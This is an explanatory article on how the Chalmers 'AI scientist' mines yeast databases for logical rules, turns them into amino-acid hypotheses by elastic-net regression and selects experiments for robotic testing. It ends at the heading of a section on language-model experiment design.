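# How the Chalmers AI scientist's closed discovery loop works

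## What the Chalmers AI scientist is

The Chalmers AI scientist is an automated research system at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden. It searches databases of published facts about yeast for patterns, turns the patterns into hypotheses, plans experiments with the help of a language model and runs them on laboratory robots. Software then compares the measurements with the prediction and stores the outcome, and the data can lead to a further hypothesis. Researchers use the term "robot scientist" for a machine that forms hypotheses, tests them with robots and interprets the results. Chalmers uses the newer name, "AI scientist", in its publicity. The journal article on the system, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), mostly calls it a framework.

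The article has seven authors, most of them at Chalmers. Daniel Brunnsåker conceived the study, wrote most of the code and performed the experiments as part of his doctoral work. Alexander Gower, also a doctoral student at the time, helped design the framework and its databases. The senior author, Ross King, holds posts at Chalmers and Cambridge and previously developed the robot scientists Adam and Eve. Eve, an automated laboratory cell developed for drug discovery, grew and sampled the yeast in the new study.

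### Yeast and what the system measures in it

*Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (baker's or brewer's yeast) is a single-celled fungus and the only organism the system has studied. Like plant and animal cells, a yeast cell keeps its DNA in a nucleus, and it shares many basic processes with them, including the control of cell division and the core of metabolism. Yeast is also cheap to grow, hardy and easy to alter genetically. Gower (2026), in *Knowledge models and inference frameworks for scientific discovery*, adds that biologists have put much of what they know about yeast into shared databases that software can process, which matters more for an automated system. Much about yeast is still unknown, however. Brunnsåker (2025), in *Automating Hypothesis Generation and Testing*, calculates that testing every pair of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes would take about 18 million experiments.

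A deletion strain is yeast from which biologists have removed one known gene. Brunnsåker compares the method to learning how an unfamiliar car works by removing one part at a time. Removing the battery stops the car from starting, while removing the muffler only makes it louder. A radiator seems useless until the weather turns hot, and some genes likewise matter only when the cell is under stress. Collections of deletion strains cover most of yeast's genes, and laboratories have recorded which chemicals each strain tolerates well or badly. The system relies mainly on these records. The robot grew only one reference strain, whose missing gene has no effect under the study's conditions, and varied the chemicals in the liquid around the cells.

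Metabolites are the small molecules that a cell takes in, converts and produces. They include amino acids, from which cells build proteins. The reference strain can make all its own amino acids, and the standard growth medium contained none, so an added amino acid supplements the cell's own production. Adding an amino acid does not always raise the amount inside the cell, so the system measures the cell's contents by mass spectrometry, which gives molecules an electric charge and separates them by their mass-to-charge ratio. Metabolomics is the measurement of many metabolites at once.

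Growth is simpler to follow because a yeast culture turns cloudy as its cells multiply, and an instrument can record the cloudiness over time. The readings form a growth curve, which typically starts flat, climbs steeply and levels off as the food runs out. The system reduces each curve to one number, the area under the curve (AUC). A stressor is a chemical that slows growth and so lowers the AUC, and resistance is the yeast's ability to keep growing despite the stressor. The AUC makes cultures easy to compare, but it leaves out the curve's shape, so a culture that starts late and then grows fast can have the same AUC as one that starts early and grows slowly.

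### One pass through the loop

The loop starts from a database of about 60,000 facts on yeast genes, traits, chemicals and metabolism. A program searches it for patterns that recur across deletion strains, using inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that finds rules in a database of logical facts. A rule is a machine-readable pattern such as "cells with decreased resistance to lithium". It only picks out a group of strains, so a second program looks for a link between belonging to that group and the level of a particular amino acid in the cell, using measurements from an earlier study of 4,678 deletion strains. The rule and the link together make a hypothesis, for instance that a low level of arginine goes with low resistance to lithium. Brunnsåker and colleagues obtained 1,933 hypotheses this way and tested the most heavily weighted ones in the laboratory.

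The language model is first used at this step, where it takes the hypothesis and a description of what the laboratory can do and writes an experimental plan. The plan names the stressor and the supplement, a compound (usually an amino acid) that the robot adds to see whether resistance changes. It also includes a negative control, a second compound that should make no difference. If the control changes resistance just as much, the effect is not specific to the supplement. A person checks the plan for safety, and software translates it into instructions for the machines.

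Robots then fill a plate of small wells, and Eve grows yeast in them for 20 hours while recording the growth curves. Other machines extract the contents of the cells for the mass spectrometer. A statistical program estimates how much the stressor and the supplement each change growth, and how far their combined effect departs from what their separate effects predict. The verdict depends on this departure, called the interaction effect. A hypothesis does well if the supplement builds up in the cells and shifts resistance in the predicted direction, while the control does not.

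The system stores the hypothesis, the plan, the exchanges with the language model and the data in a graph database, which records facts as links between items, whether or not the results support the hypothesis. The database takes its terms from ontologies, which are controlled vocabularies with defined relations between terms, so software can later find old results that bear on a new hypothesis. The system can also use the data to form its next hypothesis. A program ranks metabolites by how well their levels predict growth under the stressor, and the new hypothesis concerns the highest-ranked one that the laboratory has in stock. In the published study, the system generated a hypothesis this way once.

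One example to follow through the loop is the hypothesis that yeast cells containing less of the amino acid arginine resist caffeine better. The robot could add arginine but could not directly lower its level in the cells, so the experiment tested whether extra arginine makes yeast more sensitive to caffeine.

### Agents and closed loops

A language model is a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and can produce new text in response to instructions. In this system, an agent is a language model with one defined role, a set of instructions and some context. The term is often used much more broadly. *From Generative Molecular Design to Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes agent systems ranging from a central model that uses several tools in turn to largely autonomous systems that carry out a research task from start to finish.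 The Chalmers agents each have a narrow job in experimental design. One drafts plans, another picks the best draft and a third converts it into a file that software can check.

"Agentic AI", the phrase in the article's title, describes only part of the system, which generates hypotheses using logic and regression and evaluates them using statistics. Brunnsåker and colleagues divided the work this way because language models are unreliable with formal logic and their output is often hard to verify.

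A closed loop is a research cycle in which the results of one experiment shape the next hypothesis or experiment. A robot that works through a fixed list of tests is automated, but its loop is open because its measurements don't change what it does next. Gower draws the full cycle in eight steps: theory, hypotheses, simulation, experimental design, experiment, measurement, data analysis and a test, whose result feeds back into the theory.

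Elsewhere in the thesis, Gower uses the term in a stronger sense, for machines that make discoveries independently of people. A system can have feedback without this independence, since results may well steer the next experiment even if a scientist has to carry the files between computers. It can also run independently without feedback, as a laboratory would if it ran unattended for a month and never revised a hypothesis.

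*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review, contrasts biology with mathematics. A computer can often check a candidate solution in mathematics immediately and at almost no cost, whereas each biological test is slow, costly and only partly informative. The review concludes that the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "is still often anecdotal", even though laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientists. Coutant, Roper and colleagues, including King, had already applied such loops to yeast research in *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning* (2019).

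### When the work was done

The research is much older than the news about it. The researchers used the 6 August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and downloaded their source databases on 9 December 2024. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues had already described the process in seven steps in *Automated Generative Experimental Design via Relational Learning-Guided Large Language Models*, a poster for a 2025 conference of the Swedish research programme WASP. The last step added the results to the knowledge base and produced a report. The poster had no separate step leading from the data to a new hypothesis.

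That step appeared in the preprint *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, whose identifier is dated 24 June 2025. Its abstract covers the logic-derived hypotheses, language-model planning, automated laboratory and graph database. It reports an interaction between spermine, a compound the system used as a stressor, and the amino acid glutamate, and presents refining hypotheses from metabolite data as a proof of concept. *Agentic AI Integrated with Scientific Knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2025), the same preprint under its later title, also reports in its abstract that aminoadipate, another metabolite, partly protects yeast against formic acid. The Chalmers catalogue had an entry for that version by 31 October 2025.

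The *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* received the manuscript on 12 January 2026 and a revision on 4 April, and accepted it in May (on the 15th according to the article, on the 8th according to Gower). The typeset pages are dated 26 June 2026. Chalmers announced the study on 30 September in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). Within two days, Evertiq published *Chalmers AI-robot kan forska helt själv* (2026), Swedish for "Chalmers AI robot can do research entirely by itself", and Euronews published *Swedish researchers create an ‘AI scientist’* (2026).

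Most of the news reported in October 2026 had therefore been public for over a year. The work had gone through peer review in the meantime, which adds some credibility. But the language model was almost 26 months old at the announcement, so the study is a poor guide to how a newer model would perform in the same role.

### Discovery and autonomy

The headline of Wik's announcement combines the claim that the machine made biological discoveries with the claim that it ran its own research cycle, and the two claims need different evidence.

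The first requires the effects to be real, previously unknown and specific to the compounds in question. Brunnsåker and colleagues name two effects in their abstract, the interaction of glutamate with spermine and the protection that aminoadipate gives against formic acid. Whether the machine predicted an effect correctly is a separate question, because an experiment can reveal something new while contradicting the hypothesis that prompted it.

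The second claim depends on who made the choices, who did the work and how much earlier results guided later experiments. Euronews described the system as carrying out the full scientific process with minimal human input. Brunnsåker and colleagues, however, write that the workflow "is not fully automated" and list manual jobs, including preparing stock solutions and the safety review. They still maintain that the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond setting its scope and limitations.

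That exception is broad. According to Gower, every hypothesis in the study is a narrower version of the general statement that yeast exposed to a chemical grows differently when the level of an amino acid inside its cells is different, and the researchers used more or less that statement to constrain the search.

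## Mining yeast databases for rules

The rules behind the system's hypotheses came from a search program that counts patterns in a database, not from a language model. Brunnsåker traces the search method to papers from 1999 and 2001, and Ross King was an author of the second.

### The source databases

The store of about 60,000 facts draws on four public resources. The Saccharomyces Genome Database (SGD), a curated collection of findings on yeast genes, supplies the traits of deletion strains. Its entry for a trait generally has four parts: the type of mutant, the trait, a qualifier such as "increased", and the type of experiment. The qualifier compares the mutant with ordinary yeast. An entry might state that a strain lacking a certain gene has decreased resistance to lithium.

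ChEBI (Chemical Entities of Biological Interest) is a reference list of small molecules and ions. It gives each one a standard identifier and a place in a hierarchy. Spermine, for example, is listed under organic amino compounds. With these identifiers, software can match records of the same chemical even if laboratories used different names for it. STITCH lists interactions between chemicals and proteins.

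Yeast9 is a genome-scale metabolic model, a reconstruction of all the known chemical reactions in yeast metabolism. It links each reaction to the enzymes that speed it up and the genes that encode them. Biologists often use such models to simulate how material flows through a cell. The rule search needs only the connections, for instance that a gene encodes an enzyme whose reaction involves glutamine.

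Brunnsåker and colleagues then kept only traits that their laboratory could act on, such as resistance to a chemical, the accumulation of a compound or sensitivity to the environment. A record of a yeast colony's shape, for example, would be of little use because the laboratory's machines measure cloudiness and metabolites. According to Gower, the researchers began the design with the laboratory hardware because it was the least flexible part. Before any search began, they worked out which experiments the hardware could perform and derived the form of the hypotheses from that.

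The other filter kept only facts from systematic mutant sets, which are large collections of strains made by one procedure. Screens of these collections put thousands of strains through the same test, so the strains are easier to compare than if their records came from unrelated papers with different methods.

An earlier study used the same mining method with a different selection of facts. In *Interpreting protein abundance in Saccharomyces cerevisiae through relational learning*, Brunnsåker, Kronström and colleagues (2024) tried to predict protein levels in deletion strains and left out traits that depend on dose, including resistance to chemicals. The 2026 system relies mainly on those traits, and some of its rules include the dose.

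### Facts and rules in Datalog

The facts are in Datalog, a language in which the programmer states what is true and leaves the computer to work out the answers to queries. A Datalog fact is the name of a relation followed by the items it connects. With invented identifiers and an invented dose, the record of a caffeine test could look like this:

```
ExhibitsPhenotype(strain_12, Increased Resistance, compound_3, condition_8)
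CompoundName(compound_3, Caffeine)
Condition(condition_8, Treatment: 5 mM Caffeine)
```

The first line connects a strain to a change in resistance, a compound and a set of test conditions. The other two lines give the name of the compound and the dose. Because the record is split into separate lines, a rule can use the name with or without the dose.

A rule looks much the same but has letters in place of some of the items. The arginine and caffeine case starts from this one:

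```
Cells(A) :=
    ExhibitsPhenotype(A, Increased Resistance, B, C),
    CompoundName(B, Caffeine)
```

The line ending in ":=" is the head of the rule, and the lines below it are the body. The comma between conditions means "and". A strain A satisfies the rule if the database contains some compound B and some test condition C that make both conditions true. The rule picks out strains with increased resistance to caffeine. It places no other restriction on C, so any dose counts. The lithium rule has a third condition, which limits it to tests with 0.1 M lithium chloride. A rule "covers" the strains that satisfy it.

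The caffeine rule does not mention arginine, because that link comes from a later step, a regression on measured amino acid levels.

### Inductive logic programming

An ordinary logic program derives conclusions from rules and facts. Inductive logic programming works in the opposite direction and looks for rules that would account for known examples. The textbook version starts with background knowledge *B* (here, the database), a set of positive examples *E*⁺ and a set of negative examples *E*⁻. The aim is to find a set of rules, called a hypothesis *h*, that meets four conditions. In the formulas below, ∧ means "and", ⊨ means "logically implies", ⊭ means "does not imply" and □ stands for a contradiction.

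| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | *B* ⊭ *E*⁺ | The database alone does not already imply the positive examples |
| Sufficiency | *B* ∧ *h* ⊨ *E*⁺ | The database and the rules together do imply them |
| Weak consistency | *B* ∧ *h* ⊭ □ | The rules do not contradict the database |
| Strong consistency | *B* ∧ *h* ∧ *E*⁻ ⊭ □ | There is still no contradiction after adding the negative examples |

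Biological data rarely allow all four conditions to be met. Screens miss some effects and report some false ones, and no short list of traits accounts for thousands of deletion strains. Brunnsåker writes that he often applies sufficiency loosely in his work and usually requires only weak consistency.

The 2026 system used an even looser variant of the task, called frequent pattern mining. The program treated the deleted genes as positive examples and looked for descriptions that fit many of them. It had to find only that a fair number of strains resist caffeine and can be described briefly using the database, without explaining why they resist it.

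### The search, one condition at a time

WARMR is an algorithm for mining rules from databases. Brunnsåker and colleagues ran a simplified version of it in Aleph, a program for inductive logic programming, using a mode that collects rules as input for later analysis.

The search builds rules from the conditions in a bottom clause, which is the most specific rule that covers a given example. In effect, the bottom clause lists everything the database contains about a gene, in the terms the researchers permit. It's far too detailed to fit many other strains, but the search can reuse its conditions in shorter rules.

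The program starts with the shortest, most general rules and counts how many strains each one covers. It drops any rule whose count falls below a set threshold. It then adds one condition to each remaining rule and filters the rules the same way, repeating these steps until the rules reach a maximum length.

Dropping rare rules early loses nothing, because an extra condition can never bring in new strains. If cov(*r*) is the set of strains that rule *r* covers, then for any added condition *b*

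cov(*r* ∧ *b*) ⊆ cov(*r*).

Adding conditions to a rare rule can't make it more common, so the program can skip every longer version without counting it. This saves a lot of counting, because 100 conditions can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

A rule can count as "frequent" even if it covers very few strains. In the 2024 protein study, Brunnsåker and colleagues kept rules that covered at least 0.025% of the positive examples. With roughly 4,600 strains, that is slightly more than one strain, so a rule covering two was enough. They also capped the number of rules at 2,048 and the length of a rule at ten. The 2026 search may have used different settings.

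The researchers also decide in advance which relations a rule may contain and what kind of item may go in each position. This set of restrictions is called the language bias. In the protein study one of the permitted forms was

```
regulates(+Gene, -Gene, #Type)
```

The plus sign marks a gene already in the rule, the minus sign allows a new gene, and the hash sign marks a fixed value, here the type of regulation. This form lets a rule link one gene to another. One rule from that study matches genes that are involved in one-carbon metabolism and have a regulator whose deletion gives the cell an abnormal lifespan.

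The rules printed in the 2026 article are simpler. They describe strains with a specific change in resistance to a specific chemical, sometimes at a specific dose. Brunnsåker explains that he designed the search to produce rules resembling a typical experimental hypothesis that the available equipment could easily test. The database also contains relations for other kinds of hypothesis, such as links between drugs and metabolites, but the laboratory tests covered only the most common kind, in which a nutrient changes the effect of a stressor. Rules could in principle combine several stressors, but they would take more computing, and in trials the language models that plan the experiments tended to misinterpret such combinations.

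Mendelson, Naik and colleagues note in *GENSYNTH* that a language bias must allow a space of rules large enough to contain the right one yet small enough to search, and that success depends on how well the user tunes it. They propose an evolutionary search that works without a language bias. In the Chalmers system, a tight bias was also useful for keeping out rules that the robots could not test.

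### An invented example

The five deletion strains below, their records and the coverage threshold are invented. Suppose a rule must cover at least two of the five strains, or 40%.

| Invented strain | Record for caffeine | Record for formic acid |
|---|---|---|
| Strain 1 | Increased resistance, at 10 mM | None |
| Strain 2 | Increased resistance, at 10 mM | Decreased resistance |
| Strain 3 | Increased resistance, at 5 mM | None |
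| Strain 4 | None | None |
| Strain 5 | Decreased resistance, at 10 mM | None |

One candidate rule, "cells with increased resistance to caffeine", covers strains 1, 2 and 3, or 60% of the strains, so the program keeps it. The other, "cells with decreased resistance to formic acid", covers only strain 2, or 20%, so the program drops it and every longer rule that contains it.

At the next level, the program might add a dose to the caffeine rule, making it "cells with increased resistance to caffeine at 10 mM". The new rule no longer covers strain 3 but still covers two strains, the minimum needed to keep the rule.

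An empty cell in the table, such as strain 4's for caffeine, may mean that the strain grew normally or that nobody tested it. The count includes only strains with a matching fact, so the strain is left out in either case. Gaps in the records can therefore make a group of strains look smaller than it is. Restricting the facts to systematic mutant sets should reduce this problem, since a screen of a whole collection leaves fewer strains untested, but cannot eliminate it.

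### 735 rules, 390 of them distinct

The search produced 735 different rules. Brunnsåker and colleagues then matched them to the deletion strains with known amino acid levels. The system's next step could use only the 390 rules that mapped uniquely to strains in that dataset.

Much of the loss probably comes from rules that are worded differently but cover exactly the same strains. The data give no reason to prefer one such rule over another. For example, if every lithium record in the database came from tests at 0.1 M, "decreased resistance to lithium" and "decreased resistance to lithium at 0.1 M" would pick out the same strains. In such cases the researchers used a scored vocabulary to keep the most detailed wording. Here, that wording would help in planning an experiment because it gives a dose, but it would be chosen by convention, and the counts would not show that the effect depends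 on that dose.

The bottom clause also limits what the search could find. Brunnsåker and colleagues built it from the 25 genes with the most recorded phenotypes, about 0.4% of yeast's genes, to get the most conditions for the least computing. A rule can cover any strain, well studied or not, but the search cannot build a rule about a phenotype that isn't recorded for at least one of the 25 genes. Genes with so many recorded phenotypes may also be unusual, since deleting them seems to disturb many processes at once.

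### Logic compared with a language model

A person can check the mined rules. The caffeine rule translates into a single, unambiguous English phrase, and anyone with the database can list the strains it covers and look up the record for each. If a record is wrong, they can recalculate the rule without it. Asking a language model directly for hypotheses about yeast would have been much less work, but its free-text suggestions can't be traced to records in this way. The model may also word a suggestion differently the next time or refer to a finding that does not exist.

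The form of the rules also makes them easier to test. Each rule about a stressor names a chemical and a direction of change, and some add a dose, so much of the experiment is fixed before the language model plans it. In a 2025 poster, Brunnsåker and colleagues describe the rules as a logical scaffold that reduces hallucinations, which are plausible but unsupported statements. The argument is reasonable, but neither the poster nor the article compares the mined rules with hypotheses from a language model working alone. Language models can propose testable ideas. In a study that Brunnsåker cites and King co-authored, one suggested pairs of approved drugs against breast cancer cells, and several pairs worked together better than the standard controls.

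Some evidence suggests that mined rules carry biological information. In the 2024 study, Brunnsåker and colleagues used them to predict the levels of 2,292 proteins across deletion strains. Most of the models did only slightly better than chance, and the best explained about a third of the variation. Four of the five most predictable proteins were enzymes of amino acid metabolism, and the rules that predicted them often concerned abnormal amino acid levels, as one would expect. This is encouraging for a system that links rules to amino acids. However, the weak predictions overall suggest that a typical rule holds only a little information, and the rules in that study came from a different selection of facts.

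Because the search uses logic, it can only recombine what people have already recorded. It may connect two facts that nobody had connected before, but it can't suggest a trait, chemical or mechanism that is missing from the database. The limits on what form a rule can take narrow the search further. Brunnsåker acknowledges that the researchers have to curate and prune the search space heavily to keep the computation feasible, and that this may exclude relevant but complex patterns. He adds that discrete symbols can oversimplify a cell, whose behaviour depends on amounts and changes over time. For example, the label "increased resistance" applies equally to a strain that grows slightly better in caffeine and to one that caffeine hardly affects.

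Brunnsåker expects weaker results and more uncertain hypotheses in organisms with sparser records than yeast. Within yeast, the method works best on genes that researchers have already studied. A new hypothesis would arguably be most useful for a gene that nobody has characterised, but the databases hold few facts about such a gene, so there are few ways to include it in a rule.

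## Turning rules into predictions and choosing which to test

The mined rules only group strains, so the system makes predictions by looking for amino acids whose levels differ between the strains in a group and all other strains. The levels come from *Functional metabolomics describes the yeast biosynthetic regulome* (2016), in which Mülleder and colleagues measured the amino acids inside thousands of deletion strains.

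### From rules to yes/no columns

Regression needs a table of numbers, so the system turns each of the 390 usable rules into a column with one entry for each of the 4,678 strains. The entry is 1 if the strain satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Computer scientists call this step propositionalisation, because each entry records whether a simple proposition about a strain is true. The regression then uses these columns to predict the measured level of an amino acid.

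The table below reuses the five invented strains from the rule-mining example and adds invented arginine levels.

| Invented strain | Increased resistance to caffeine | Increased resistance to caffeine at 10 mM | Arginine level (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Strain 2 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Strain 3 | 1 | 0 | 85 |
| Strain 4 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| Strain 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The three strains that satisfy the first rule have an average arginine level of 85, and the other two average 105. An ordinary regression on that column alone gives a coefficient of −20, the difference between the averages. With many columns, a rule's coefficient estimates the difference in arginine level between strains that satisfy the rule and strains that don't, when their other entries are the same.

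Strains 4 and 5 both get a 0, but strain 5 is unusually sensitive to caffeine and strain 4 has no caffeine record. The regression therefore compares resistant strains with a mixture of sensitive, normal and untested ones. If some of the untested strains are resistant, the estimated difference will usually be too small.

### The elastic net

Many of the columns overlap, like the two caffeine columns above. Ordinary regression gives unstable coefficients for such columns, because it can raise one coefficient and lower the other with little effect on the predictions. Brunnsåker and colleagues instead used the elastic net, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients in two ways. In a common notation, it finds the coefficients that minimise

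(1/2*n*) Σⱼ (*y*ⱼ − *ŷ*ⱼ)² + *αρ* Σᵢ |*β*ᵢ| + ½*α*(1 − *ρ*) Σᵢ *β*ᵢ²

where the prediction for strain *j* is

*ŷ*ⱼ = *β*₀ + Σᵢ *β*ᵢ*x*ᵢⱼ.

Here *n* is the number of strains, *y*ⱼ is the measured amino acid level in strain *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if strain *j* satisfies rule *i* and 0 otherwise. The coefficient of rule *i* is *β*ᵢ, and *β*₀ is the predicted level for a strain that satisfies none of the rules. *α* controls the overall strength of the penalties, and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, divides that strength between them.

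The first term measures the prediction error. Without the other two, the method would be ordinary regression.

The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This penalty grows at the same rate however small a coefficient is, so a rule that barely improves the predictions ends up with a coefficient of exactly zero.

The third term adds up the squares of the coefficients, so it penalizes one large coefficient more than two of half the size. It therefore tends to spread weight across overlapping rules. With only the second term, the regression might keep one of them and drop the rest more or less arbitrarily.

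The effect is easiest to see with a single column, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If *r* is the covariance between the column and the amino acid level, the best coefficient is

*β* = sign(*r*) · max(|*r*| − *αρ*, 0) / (1 + *α*(1 − *ρ*)).

With *α* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, a covariance of −0.30 gives a coefficient of about −0.24. A covariance of 0.04 is below the threshold of 0.05, so its coefficient is zero. Stronger penalties would leave fewer rules with a nonzero coefficient and so produce fewer hypotheses. The main text of the article does not give the settings used.

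### Cross-validation and the 1,933 hypotheses

A regression with 390 columns can fit accidental patterns in its data, so the system checks its predictions on strains that it left out of the fitting. In tenfold cross-validation, a program divides the strains into ten parts, here about 468 strains each. It fits the regression to nine parts and predicts the amino acid level in the tenth, then repeats the process until it has left out each part once. The usual score is

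*R*² = 1 − Σⱼ (*y*ⱼ − *ŷ*ⱼ)² / Σⱼ (*y*ⱼ − *ȳ*)²

where *ȳ* is the average measured level. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for every strain scores 0. A negative score means that the rules predict the amino acid worse than the average does, and Brunnsåker and colleagues dropped any amino acid with a negative cross-validated *R*². This is a low bar, since an amino acid can pass even if the rules explain only 1% of its variation.

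Each rule now has ten coefficients for each remaining amino acid, one from each fit. The system averages them and discards the rule for that amino acid if the average is zero. This test is also lenient, because a rule with a coefficient of −0.5 in one fit and zero in the other nine averages −0.05 and stays in the pool.

The system also scales the coefficients so that the largest absolute value is 1. For example, coefficients of −20, 8 and 4 become −1, 0.4 and 0.2. It probably does this separately for each amino acid. If so, we can use the weights to rank the hypotheses about arginine, but not to compare the best of them with the best one about lysine, because even an amino acid that the rules predict poorly has a hypothesis with a weight of 1 or −1.

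The result was 1,933 hypotheses about 16 of the 20 standard amino acids. A chart in Brunnsåker's thesis includes all but cysteine, glycine, phenylalanine and tryptophan. The 390 rules and 16 amino acids form 6,240 possible pairs, about 31% of which became hypotheses.

The article calls the 1,933 hypotheses independent, but many of them share a rule. On average, each rule appears in about five hypotheses, each with a different amino acid. The same chart shows that some rules have a positive coefficient for one amino acid and a negative one for another. The hypotheses therefore represent far fewer than 1,933 separate biological ideas.

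### Reversing the arginine and caffeine hypothesis

The caffeine rule had a negative coefficient for arginine, meaning that caffeine-resistant strains tend to contain less arginine than strains with otherwise similar entries. The system turned this into the hypothesis that a lower level of arginine makes yeast more resistant to caffeine. This goes beyond the regression, which predicts arginine from resistance, because a correlation alone gives no evidence that arginine affects resistance rather than the reverse.

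Gower explains that the researchers restricted the system to experiments that raise the level of an amino acid, because the robot could add one but not remove it. The tested statement was therefore that more arginine makes yeast less resistant to caffeine, which is the reverse of the mined statement.

The system reversed three of the seven mined hypotheses that it tested in new experiments.

| Mined hypothesis | Prediction for the experiment | Reversed? |
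|---|---|---|
| Less arginine, more resistance to caffeine | Added arginine lowers resistance | Yes |
| More glutamate, less resistance to spermine | Added glutamate lowers resistance | No |
| More glutamate, less resistance to formic acid | Added glutamate lowers resistance | No |
| Less glutamine, less resistance to acetic acid | Added glutamine raises resistance | Yes |
| More lysine, less resistance to 30% sucrose | Added lysine lowers resistance | No |
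| Less arginine, less resistance to 0.1 M lithium chloride | Added arginine raises resistance | Yes |
| More proline, more resistance to lactic acid | Added proline raises resistance | No |

The reversed statement does not follow from the original. For example, losing arginine might protect yeast from caffeine, but adding more might make no difference if ordinary yeast already has enough. The reversal works if the relationship is roughly linear, because raising arginine then has the opposite effect to lowering it. Since the relationship may not be linear, a failed test of a reversed hypothesis is weak evidence against the mined one.

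Using a supplement outside the cell to test a level inside it adds another assumption. Gower divides the final hypothesis into two statements. The first is that a 20-hour culture in 5 mM caffeine has a lower AUC if the medium also contains 5 mM arginine. The second is that this supplement raises the arginine level inside the cells. If the supplement slows growth without raising the internal level, it affects yeast in caffeine in some way, but the experiment hasn't tested the proposed cause.

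### Choosing a hypothesis and a negative control

Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system selected the highest-weighted hypothesis for each amino acid. A high weight means a strong association across the deletion strains after allowing for the other rules. Rules with high weights tend to combine a clear difference in amino acid level with a reasonable number of strains, because a rule covering only a handful can improve the overall fit very little. The weight doesn't reflect whether biologists already know about the effect or have a plausible mechanism for it.

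The tests don't quite match this description. One hypothesis for each of the five amino acids tested would have made five, but the system ran new experiments on seven mined hypotheses, including two each for arginine and glutamate. Proline also had a second hypothesis, which the researchers checked against stored data. The system can't simply have taken the strongest positive and strongest negative links, because the two hypotheses for each of these three amino acids have coefficients with the same sign. It may have moved down the ranking, for instance because some chemicals were unavailable or unsafe, but the main text gives no reason for the extra hypotheses or for the choice of the five amino acids.

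For each hypothesis, the system also uses the regression to pick a negative control, a second amino acid whose coefficient for the same rule is zero. In the caffeine experiment, the control was alanine, which helps show whether an effect comes from amino acids in general, for example from the extra nitrogen they contain.

A zero is some evidence that a rule and an amino acid are unrelated. Since the system averages ten fits, the coefficient must normally be zero in all of them. But the zero only means that the regression predicted alanine without using the caffeine rule. The rule may overlap with another that received the weight instead, or the penalties may have reduced the coefficient of a weak link to zero. Added alanine could also still affect cells in caffeine, since neither the resistance records nor the amino acid levels come from an experiment that combined alanine with caffeine.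 In several of the experiments, the control did change growth under the stressor.

### From mutants to ordinary yeast

The hypotheses are based on differences between mutants, but the experiments change the food of a strain that behaves like ordinary yeast, so a correlation across mutants may not hold in the experiments. Brunnsåker warns in the thesis that a feature can reliably predict an outcome without helping to cause it, for example because something else causes both. If deleting a gene lowers arginine and separately makes the cell resistant to caffeine, low arginine and resistance will occur together across strains, but adding arginine to ordinary yeast will not affect resistance.

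Arginine could plausibly affect the response to caffeine through TORC1, a group of proteins that adjusts growth to the supply of nutrients. Caffeine inhibits TORC1, and arginine is closely tied to TORC1 activity. Brunnsåker and colleagues think TORC1 probably explains the interaction. TORC1 could also explain the correlation without a direct effect of arginine, since a deletion that disturbs TORC1 could change both the arginine level and the response to caffeine.

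The regression also uses the level of each amino acid, although the cell may respond to its flux, the rate at which the amino acid passes through a reaction. If a cell starts to make and use arginine twice as fast, the arginine level can stay the same. Mülleder and colleagues measured levels in cells growing without the stressor, so the data can't show how caffeine changes the use of arginine.

The model is also linear. With yes/no columns, this means the effects of different rules add up, even if one deletion causes several of the recorded traits. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions may fail, but defend linearity because it makes the model easier to interpret. They suggest measuring fluxes and using nonlinear or dynamic models in future, though the resulting hypotheses could be harder to understand.

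The regression can still be a source of ideas despite this, because hypotheses are accepted or rejected based on laboratory tests, not the correlation. A poor idea therefore mainly wastes an experiment. But it's unclear how much ranking hypotheses by weight helps to find better candidates, because Brunnsåker and colleagues did not test low-weighted or randomly chosen ones for comparison.

### Information per unit cost

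Choosing the highest weight is a simple policy. Brunnsåker sets out a more ambitious one in the thesis, based on information theory. The information in an outcome *x* is

*I*(*x*) = −log *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is its probability before the experiment. Unlikely outcomes carry more information. The expected information of an experiment *e*, written *I*(*e*), is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its cost *C*(*e*) can combine money, time and materials. The system would then choose the experiment with the highest value of

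*I*(*e*) / *C*(*e*).

If an experiment has two equally likely outcomes and takes two days, its expected information is 1 bit, or 0.5 bits per day. A second experiment has outcomes with probabilities of 90% and 10% and takes half a day. Its expected information is only about 0.47 bits, but that is 0.94 bits per day, so it's the better choice. The formula can give noisy experiments too high a score, because measurement noise also makes results unpredictable. A stricter version would count only the expected reduction in uncertainty about the hypothesis.

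The Chalmers system computed neither version. Its weights are regression coefficients, not probabilities, so they can't go into the formula directly. If a high weight meant high confidence, testing the top-weighted hypotheses would often yield the least information. Brunnsåker writes that there were generally too few experiments to justify a full calculation, and that the system took account of information and cost only "softly", by prompting the language model to favour informative choices. This produces a judgement in words, with no probability or cost that anyone could check afterwards.

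An earlier robot scientist, Adam, did select its experiments by cost. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes how Adam looked for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which probably exist in yeast although nobody knows which genes encode them. Adam used active learning, in which a program chooses the data it will learn from next, to keep down the total cost of matching all the enzymes in one pathway to their genes. It updated its model after each result before choosing again. That approach suits a search in which one result can rule out several candidate answers. The Chalmers hypotheses are less closely connected, so a result for arginine and caffeine gives little information about lysine and sucrose.

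Weighing the time and materials each experiment needed would also have made little difference to most of the choices in the Chalmers study, since each new experiment used its own plate and ran for 20 hours. It matters more when the database already holds a suitable experiment. This was the case for the hypothesis about proline and formic acid, which was checked with a database query instead of another plate.

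## Designing the experiment with language models

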